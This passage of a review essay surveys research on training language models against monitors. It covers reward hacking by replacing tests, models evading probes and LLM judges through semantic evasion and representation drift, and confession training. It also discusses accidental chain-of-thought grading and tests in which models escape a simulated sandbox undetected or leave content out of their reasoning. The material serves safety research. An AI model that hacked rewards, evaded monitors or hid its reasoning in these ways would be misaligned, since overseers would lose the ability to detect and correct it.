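*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't prevent a linear score from ranking examples by class when the class averages are equal. Suppose honest answers always score 0, while hacks score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 catches 75% of the hacks with no false alarms. Nonlinear readers may recover even more. In the XOR code described earlier, the average message is the same for both values of the hidden bit, so LEACE would leave the code unchanged and a nonlinear reader would still recover the bit every time.

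Guarding against every reader is harder. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that complete erasure may also remove other information, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes existing methods as still vulnerable to nonlinear readers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that no reader can recover the attribute, and that the edit removes nothing else, if two conditions hold. The edited representation is statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder given both the representation and the attribute can reconstruct the original activations exactly. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and they caution that training may not achieve either condition.

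These methods suit developers who want to remove the information. A developer who penalises the model when a probe flags a behaviour wants the behaviour to disappear, but also wants the probe to still detect it if it returns.

### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how such penalties affect a language model. They built three tasks in which reward hacking emerged without prompting or preparatory training to encourage it.

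| Task | Main reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can replace the tests |
| Medical advice | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, detail and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts can pay |

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with GRPO and without chain of thought. They ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which mainly determined the order of the training prompts.

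Most of the experiments used the coding task. One monitor was a probe at layer 22 of 36, trained to recognise deception in unrelated tasks. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, which read only the prompt and the answer. A flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. With the judge, the final models solved slightly more problems than the original model but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. With the probe, they solved slightly fewer than the original.

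### Two ways to lower a probe's score

A probe's score can fall because the text has changed or because the model now represents the same text differently. Let s₀(x) be the probe's score for text x when it reads the original model's activations, and s(x) its score when it reads the trained model's. In semantic evasion, the model writes hacks that the probe would misjudge even from the original activations, so s₀(x) is low. Representation drift is the difference between the two scores:

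drift = s(x) − s₀(x)

Suppose hacks score 0.80 at the start of training and the probe flags anything above 0.48. If later hacks score 0.60 on the original model's activations and 0.36 on the trained model's, the change in text accounts for 0.20 of the fall and drift for 0.24. Without the drift, the probe would still have flagged them.

In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and drift appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. A developer who examined only the final model would find both evasion and drift, and could easily assume that the change in activations had made the hacking possible.

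The drift averaged −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier studies had found such shifts when a probe supplied most of the reward or when its gradient entered the loss directly. Here an ordinary penalty was enough, which is surprising given how the policy gradient works. When a probe reads the model in training, the reward for a given answer m depends on the weights, so the full gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

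∇E[R] = E[R(m) ∇log p(m)] + E[∇R(m)]

The second term would change the activations for a fixed answer, but GRPO treats each reward as a constant and leaves this term out. The drift must therefore come indirectly from updates that make low-scoring answers more likely, since those updates change the same weights. It is unclear why these updates lower the probe's score so consistently.

Probes at other layers, which did not affect the reward, help show where the change happened. Drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The later layers apparently still encoded what the probes had learned to detect. As in the earlier two-line example, training changed what one fixed reader could extract without removing the information from the whole model. A new probe trained on layer 22 would help show whether that layer still encoded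 the information.

### Probes trained on the same task

A better probe might be harder to evade. The researchers trained one on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, then used it as a penalty in repeats of those runs with the same seeds and in seven runs with new seeds.

| Probe and runs | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other tasks | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on coding hacks, same seeds | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
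| Trained on coding hacks, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The new probe suppressed hacking with both old and new seeds. With new seeds, however, the drift returned and was at least as large as with the original probe, even though little more than the order of the prompts had changed. Repeating a complete training run to get a probe suited to that run would also be too expensive for most developers.

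Drift without hacking can also happen with a less specialised probe. In one run, the researchers set the original probe's threshold low enough that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never learned to hack, so every warning was a false alarm. By the end of training the probe gave almost no warnings, and the average drift was −0.2. The drift made the probe more accurate in that run by removing false alarms, but when the researchers tested the probe on hacks from other runs, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. This loss was not visible in the model's answers. To detect it, a developer would have to keep the original model and compare the probe's scores on the two models, or test the probe on stored examples of hacking.

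### Random errors and learnable errors

To separate a monitor's accuracy from its predictability, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing some at random. A model can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. Simulated monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

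The expected rewards partly explain this. Let c be the share of hacks that a monitor flags and f the share of honest attempts that it flags. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. Around the time hacking took off, the model solved about 35% of the problems it attempted honestly, so the average rewards were

hack: 3.5 − 3c

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f

With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. More generally, the honest attempt earns more only if c exceeds f by more than 0.65. The same calculation can use the rates at which the real monitors flagged answers in tests before training.

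| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

By this estimate, hacking earned more reward than honesty with the probe and about as much with the judge, even before the model learned any evasion. So evasion doesn't explain all of the real monitors' failures. But the 70% accurate monitor gave hacking a larger advantage than either real monitor and still did at least as well, which supports the researchers' conclusion that it matters whether a model can learn a monitor's errors. The figures are only a rough guide, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem and a model has to discover the hack before the hack's reward matters.

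A judge's accuracy before training also predicted little about how well it worked in training. GLM 5.1 was correct on 85.2% of test cases and Qwen3 235B on 85.7%, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the study compared only four. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

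Replacing a judge after training may not restore detection. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same runs, with wide confidence intervals. The model had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses the judges shared.

### How much weight to give the monitor

A stronger penalty does more to stop hacking but also rewards the model more for evading the monitor. The researchers measured the penalty's relative strength as the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged. They varied this ratio by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for a warning, and whether the penalty rose with the monitor's score. Runs with a higher ratio had less hacking (correlation −0.65) but more drift in the probe's score (correlation with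 signed drift −0.24).

Very strong pressure could also make a run collapse, so that the model gave only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, but in only 12 of the 670 runs across the whole study. The collapsed runs that had been trained against probes had an average drift of −0.62.

Screening, a gentler option, drops flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe prevented drift completely, but hacking could still spread through semantic evasion. Screening with judges had no benefit. Even with perfect labels, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in training and continued to reinforce test replacement.

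Making honest work more rewarding by using easier problems also reduced hacking. In unmonitored training, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, and doubling the length of training hardly changed the results. These findings fit the expected-reward calculation, since a higher success rate raises the expected reward for an honest attempt, and the original model's average success rate was 20% on the standard set and 49% on the easier one.

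Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and used easier problems. With probes they screened outputs instead of penalizing them, and with judges they chose a stronger one. On medical advice, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level seen in training without the loophole. On biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of the hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in its own dataset, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.

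Even the successful judge only partly restored the intended result. On average, a reference article supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the reward had no loophole.

### Probes as the source of reward

A probe's score can also serve as the main reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores this way to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

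A stronger model with web search checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers. One probe, trained on the resulting labels, locates factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe gives a claim a score of at least 0.7, the system prompts Gemma to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes estimate whether a correction or retraction has resolved the error, and their scores supply the reward. The original Gemma also checks that the text is, for example, legible and specific.

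During training, all four probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text, never from the model being trained. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Having the stronger model check each correction with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. At each correction, it sampled 32 attempts, identified the most common action among them (such as a retraction) and used the probes to choose the best attempt at that action. The table breaks down this reduction, using averages calculated from the study's three runs.

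| Stage | Hallucinations per response | Share of the reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Corrections inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Counting the errors that corrections resolve, minus new ones | 7.4 | 13 |

So the trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less. Most of the improvement came from inserting corrections into the response, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its text. The original model hallucinated about 31% less with the same detection system and its own corrections. The trained model's uncorrected responses contained about as many claims as the original's, so it did not improve simply by saying less.

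As a side effect not reflected in the headline figure, training made the model give up almost every true claim that the detection probe wrongly flagged. The original model stood by such claims 37% of the time. Standing by a claim earned no reward, so training favoured giving in to every warning, including false ones.

### What the probes could still read

Once the model is in use, the detection probes read the trained model itself. The study found that they caught 62% of the original model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's when the system did not insert corrections, and 62% and 56% when it did. Some of the larger gap may come from the text, because the corrections had already prevented many hallucinations and those that remained may have been harder to detect.

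Prasad and colleagues also tested the probes that had supplied the reward by using them to choose the best of 32 corrections, based on either the frozen model's activations or the trained model's. The chosen corrections resolved about 55% of correctly flagged errors in both cases, so training had preserved the probes' ability to identify good corrections.

### What a frozen copy blocks

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the reward for a given text stays the same however the trained model's weights change. The term E[∇R(m)] in the full gradient is therefore zero. More importantly, the model can't get a higher reward through representation drift, that is, by representing the same text differently.

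The reward still depends on the text the model writes. If the frozen model and probe score a certain kind of answer incorrectly, training can make that kind of answer more common, so semantic evasion remains possible. The choice of training examples is another possible route, because the detection probe determines which claims the model is trained to correct. The trained model's activations can also change as a side effect of learning to write differently, even though the reward doesn't favour any particular change.

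Reading the copy also loses one advantage of monitoring activations, the chance of detecting what the trained model hasn't written. The copy's activations depend only on the prompt and the text, so a probe on them can't detect anything in the trained model's internal state that the text doesn't reveal. In effect, the frozen model and its probe form a reward model that reads text.

### Why the two results differ

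The frozen copy is the obvious explanation for why Goodfire's probes held up better, but the experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Probe penalty on coding | RLFR |
|---|---|---|
| Activations the probe reads | The model in training | A frozen copy of the original |
| Probe's training data | Deception in unrelated tasks | More than 600,000 graded corrections and retractions from the same task |
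| Rewards for the unwanted behaviour | A hack earns 3.5 points if the probe misses it | None for a hallucination itself |
| Test of the reward probe afterwards | Change in its score for the same text | Quality of the attempts it selects |

A frozen copy probably would not have prevented hacking in the coding task. It would have removed the incentive for the later drift, but it would not have stopped the semantic evasion that came first and let hacking spread, because semantic evasion by definition works on the original model's activations.

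The difference in rewards may matter more. In the coding task, a hack that the probe missed received the same reward as a correct solution. In RLFR, a correction that misled the probe could receive a high reward, but no other part of the reward favoured false claims. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and caution that further training could change this. The biography task also used a probe for hallucinations, but doubling the reward for detail meant that inventing facts increased the total reward, and the probe barely reduced them.

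RLFR also penalized the model more heavily for departing from a reference version of itself. The penalty had a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.001 in the coding task, although the researchers updated the reference during training.

The two studies also measured different things. If every score fell by 0.24, a probe would still rank attempts in the same order, but many hacks could drop below a threshold of 0.48. The Goodfire probes that supplied the reward passed a ranking test. The detection probe does use a threshold, and the share of hallucinations it caught stayed fairly stable, but the reward never depended on its score for the model's corrections. The results don't show whether a probe that supplies the reward would still work as a threshold monitor on the trained model.

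## Whether an overseer's reading should be used for training

Including a monitor's verdict in the reward has sometimes reduced misbehaviour, but it has often made the remaining misbehaviour harder for the monitor to detect. Researchers disagree about whether a developer should ever accept that trade-off and whether ordinary training already involves it.

### Training only on the output

The strictest rule comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produced it, and the technique a developer uses to analyse that method. He argues that developers should train only on the output, because they use the analysis to detect misbehaviour and would lose that ability where they most need it if they trained on it.

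Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, before there were reasoning models. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. A developer can't tell from the detector alone how much of each the training has produced, because the warnings stop in both cases.

OpenAI took a similar but more conditional position after experimenting with a chain-of-thought penalty. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, it advised against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models until researchers understand the effects better. Korbak and colleagues describe chain-of-thought monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, and only ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

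Keeping a monitor out of training also helps research. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this the main benefit. If nobody has trained the reasoning to look good, researchers can use it to study how a training environment affects the way a model thinks.

The rule is hard to follow, however. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one as breaking it. OpenAI conceded that fixing only the flaws its monitor found might push a model toward hacks the monitor couldn't find, though it had seen no evidence of this. Developers also face commercial pressures, because reasoning tokens cost money and users like to see the reasoning, which gives developers a motive to make it presentable. Mowshowitz suggests having the model first decide, in a short hidden chain of thought, whether the full reasoning will be safe to show. If not, the developer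 would hide or summarise the reasoning instead of training the model to clean it up.

The chain of thought might be unreliable even if developers never optimise against it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it would probably be better not to do so, but worried that people saw this as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought. A more ordinary reason for doubt is that, in the spillover experiments, penalising only the answer also removed remarks from the reasoning.

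### Training on internal states

Neel Nanda, who co-authored the study of probe penalties, thinks researchers should at least investigate training on internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, quotes his argument that some aims are easier to specify from a model's internal states than from its behaviour. One such aim is that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Suppose two models both decline to cheat on a test, one because it recognises the test and the other because it would never cheat. A reward based on their answers can't favour the second model, but one based on their activations might.

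Goodfire has the most ambitious programme of this kind, which it describes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Its aim is to find out what a model would learn from each training example and let the developer choose which parts to keep. One of its tools is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can then label the features in words. Let d_j be the direction of feature j in the activations, f_j(t) its strength at token t, and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. Averaging over tokens gives a rough measure of how much the example affects that feature:

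a_j = average over t of f_j(t) · (g_t · d_j)

Goodfire applied this measure to a text that did simple mathematics in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. The measure picked out features for both, along with incidental ones such as encouraging language. A developer who wants only the mathematics could delete the pirate directions from the gradient, but this eventually fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. Goodfire says that other methods have kept working so far, and that they share the principle of not working against the gradient.

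Goodfire's main evidence is the hallucination work, in which the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire acknowledges that simply backpropagating through a probe tends to ruin the probe, and that using interpretability in training could compromise it as an independent test. It therefore proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer can use slower, more thorough tools for a single examination before release. But most successful interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a change that defeats the training tools might defeat the test tools as well. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

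The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has also written what he calls a "highly contingent" defence of training with interpretability in the loop. One important condition is that the reward updates only the part of the system that chooses actions, while separate predictive training determines the representations that the probe reads. The system then can't raise its reward by encoding the same thought differently, though it could still favour thoughts that the probe misjudges. Language models don't normally have this separation, because reinforcement learning updates weights that both represent the situation and choose the next token.

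### How different is ordinary training?

Nanda also objects to treating monitors as a special case. He argues that all such training applies optimisation pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs and mostly reject it for the chain of thought, but he sees no fundamental reason for the difference and thinks the right choice depends on facts that researchers don't yet know.

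*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* builds on this argument and tentatively favours using some proxies, perhaps many, in training. It notes that developers have long trained models on what human or AI judges think of their answers, and that the resulting models are helpful and honest in most contexts, with exceptions such as overselling incomplete work and reward hacking. This record is some evidence that proxies can work, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models would look just as good to the judges if the training also produced bad behaviour that the judges can't see.

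The alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees that the cases are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He considers training on human approval a uniquely bad method because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. So treating the cases consistently could mean changing either practice.

The cases also differ in why the output matters. Users receive the answers, so a penalty that makes them less rude helps users whatever the model represents internally. A developer cares about reasoning that mentions cheating mainly because it is evidence of cheating. If the cheating continues, training the model not to mention it only removes that evidence.

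How a developer uses that evidence matters too. The essay cites Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, and an example with 100 candidate models shows why the difference could be large. Suppose 20 are honest, 75 misbehave in ways a monitor detects, and 5 misbehave undetectably. If the developer discards every model the monitor flags, 25 remain, and 80% of them are honest.

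Now suppose the developer trains the 75 detectable models against the monitor until all of them pass. If half become honest and half learn to evade it, the developer has 57.5 honest models on average, but a model that passes is now only 57.5% likely to be honest. For a pass to be as informative as it is under screening, at least 80% of the 75 would have to become honest. A developer usually can't measure that percentage without another test of honesty.

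Screening is expensive because the developer discards 75 trained models, but it applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. Picking one model from 100 amounts to fewer than 7 bits of selection, while reinforcement learning may use the monitor's verdict on millions of attempts. However, a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is gradually turning the screen into a training signal.

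Byrnes raises a different problem for the essay's proposal to continue alignment training throughout a model's development. He expects open-ended learning to dilute whatever good character the early training instilled. The essay replies that regular alignment training could reinforce that character, much as people interpret new experiences through values they already hold. Byrnes answers that such training relies on the model having learned from human writing that people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone in the training text lied immediately after promising honesty, training a model to promise honesty would make it lie. Anwar and colleagues' constraint on answers addresses a similar danger over a single stage of training, but they did not test it during open-ended learning.

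### Design choices and their evidence

A developer first has to decide which readers will supply rewards and which will only watch. The best evidence for keeping a chain-of-thought monitor out of the reward is still OpenAI's coding experiment, in which a penalty based on the monitor made it almost useless. But some monitors missed most hacks even when they were kept out of the reward. The informativeness reward that Anwar and colleagues tested avoids training against a monitor. There seems to be no published test of whether a chain-of-thought monitor works better after training on a probe than a probe does after training on the chain of thought.

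Holding some readers out of training is useful only if they don't share the weaknesses of the readers used in training. Wong and colleagues found that held-out language-model judges lost accuracy along with the judge that supplied the penalty, but held-out probes at later layers did better. This suggests holding out readers that use different information, rather than another language model that reads the same text. Goodfire's proposal to separate training tools from test tools goes further in this direction, but nobody appears to have tested it on a model trained against the training tools.

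Prasad and colleagues report one encouraging result for probes that read a frozen copy of the model: their reward probes could still identify good corrections after training. A direct comparison is still missing. It would use the same probe to read the live model in some runs and a frozen copy in others, with the task and rewards unchanged.

A freshly trained reader can show that information remains after the original reader has stopped detecting it, as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's work on demographic attributes. This test needs new examples with known labels, which are hard to get for misbehaviour that no one can see. Wong and colleagues did not run it at the penalised layer. If a developer uses the fresh reader to decide what to train on next, that reader is no longer an independent check.

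Finally, a developer can reward different parts of the output separately. Reward targeting did this for the reasoning and the answer, with partial success. OpenAI has tried a version that adds an output whose only purpose is to be honest.

### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, on request, after its ordinary answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce any reward the model got by cheating.

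A small example shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 point and a developer subtracts 2 points if the model admits to it. Hacking and admitting it earns −1, while hacking and denying it earns 1. With a separate confession worth 1 point if the judge considers it honest, the totals are:

| What the model does | Answer reward | Confession reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks and admits it | 1 | 1 |
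| Hacks and denies it, and the judge notices | 1 | 0 |
| Hacks and denies it, and the judge is fooled | 1 | 1 |

If the judge recognises honest admissions, a model never earns more reward by denying misbehaviour than by admitting it, but it earns just as much with a lie that fools the judge. The method therefore assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing such a lie. Joglekar and colleagues call honesty the path of least resistance, and found some support for this assumption, especially when the misbehaviour was egregious.

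The model was tested in situations unlike its training that could lead to hallucination, failures to follow instructions, scheming or reward hacking. When it lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training improved this honesty only modestly, which suggests that asking for a separate report accounted for much of the effect. Averaged over the tests designed to cause misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

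A confession doesn't prevent the behaviour it reports. OpenAI proposes using confessions to monitor models, reject bad answers and warn users. A model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise, and it can learn to exploit the judge of its confessions as it can any other reader. If the judge were lenient toward false admissions, for instance, the model might learn to confess to things it hadn't done. The separation would also end if a developer started penalising answers based on what the confessions said, because admissions would then lower the model's reward.

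### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers who intend to keep the chain of thought out of the reward have sometimes failed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined several cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples but concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic seems to have exposed the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 because its priorities about avoiding such training were unclear.

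Redwood Research thinks a few hours of work could have exposed the larger error. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For the smaller error, the same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding an affected example. A more scalable test is to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and see whether the reward changes.

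The damage from the error is harder to measure than the error itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the chain of thought. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so pressure on one affects the other, and he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report for Mythos, and Redwood offers this as a reason why protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority.

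OpenAI found a similar problem in its own models after building a system to detect it automatically. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, language-model graders had received the chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores, measured with the metric from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

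Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about the risk of deploying the models. The remaining concern is that both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts per million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, which would fit 1% of the affected attempts.) Training might remove these remarks without changing the overall monitorability score. Because the run was so large, even a tiny share of it could exceed all the training in most published experiments on obfuscation.

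OpenAI had run experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found this evidence persuasive for the properties OpenAI tested, but noted that rare remarks about bad intentions might disappear at a different rate. It estimated a chance of about 3% that the accidental grading had suppressed such remarks. A model affected in this way might still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, since it would need the reasoning for the task. Losing early evidence that the model had bad goals would be the greater loss.

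Redwood also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning, and training pressure on answers can also affect the reasoning. Either effect might matter more than a small amount of direct grading.

### Monitorability in current models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken in *Loss of Oversight*. Jordan Taylor personally thought at the time that oversight was "pretty decent", but that models might be unusually easy to oversee compared with later ones. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening,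 some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If this ability doubled every year, as Redwood's time horizon for a broader set of tasks had, such an increase would take about 2.7 years. The two measures use different problems and different people, so they don't form a single trend, but the jump suggests that models need to write down less of their work than they did recently.

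Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. This tested whether models could omit content when instructed, so it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, but the model still refused in 64% of runs. The 45% figure excludes these refusals. If the model attempted to escape in all the remaining runs,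 it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Some models also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. So if a model has learned that such readers exist, they can influence what it writes even when their verdicts are never used in the reward.

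AISI still treats monitors as a core way to stop agents before they cause harm. According to Ifeng, AISI considers them most useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, and sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. These tests don't isolate the cause of the decline, so they don't show that training against monitors produced it. In its own study of what affects monitorability, OpenAI points to better pretraining and new network designs as well as reinforcement learning. Keeping monitors out of the reward wouldn't prevent losses of monitorability from those causes.

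### Turning to activations

As reasoning text becomes less informative, developers have more reason to monitor activations. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Its paper *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes and adds a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People handle the response.

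Anthropic is also moving toward monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that these monitors are more urgent because Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

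Goodfire wants to reserve tools of this kind for testing because they can express more than the tools it would use in training, which need less compute. If a developer instead rewarded a model for activations that produced reassuring descriptions, the descriptions could become less reliable just as the developer came to depend on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the model under study fixed while they trained their verbalizer, so their results don't show how reliable its descriptions would remain if the model were rewarded in this way.
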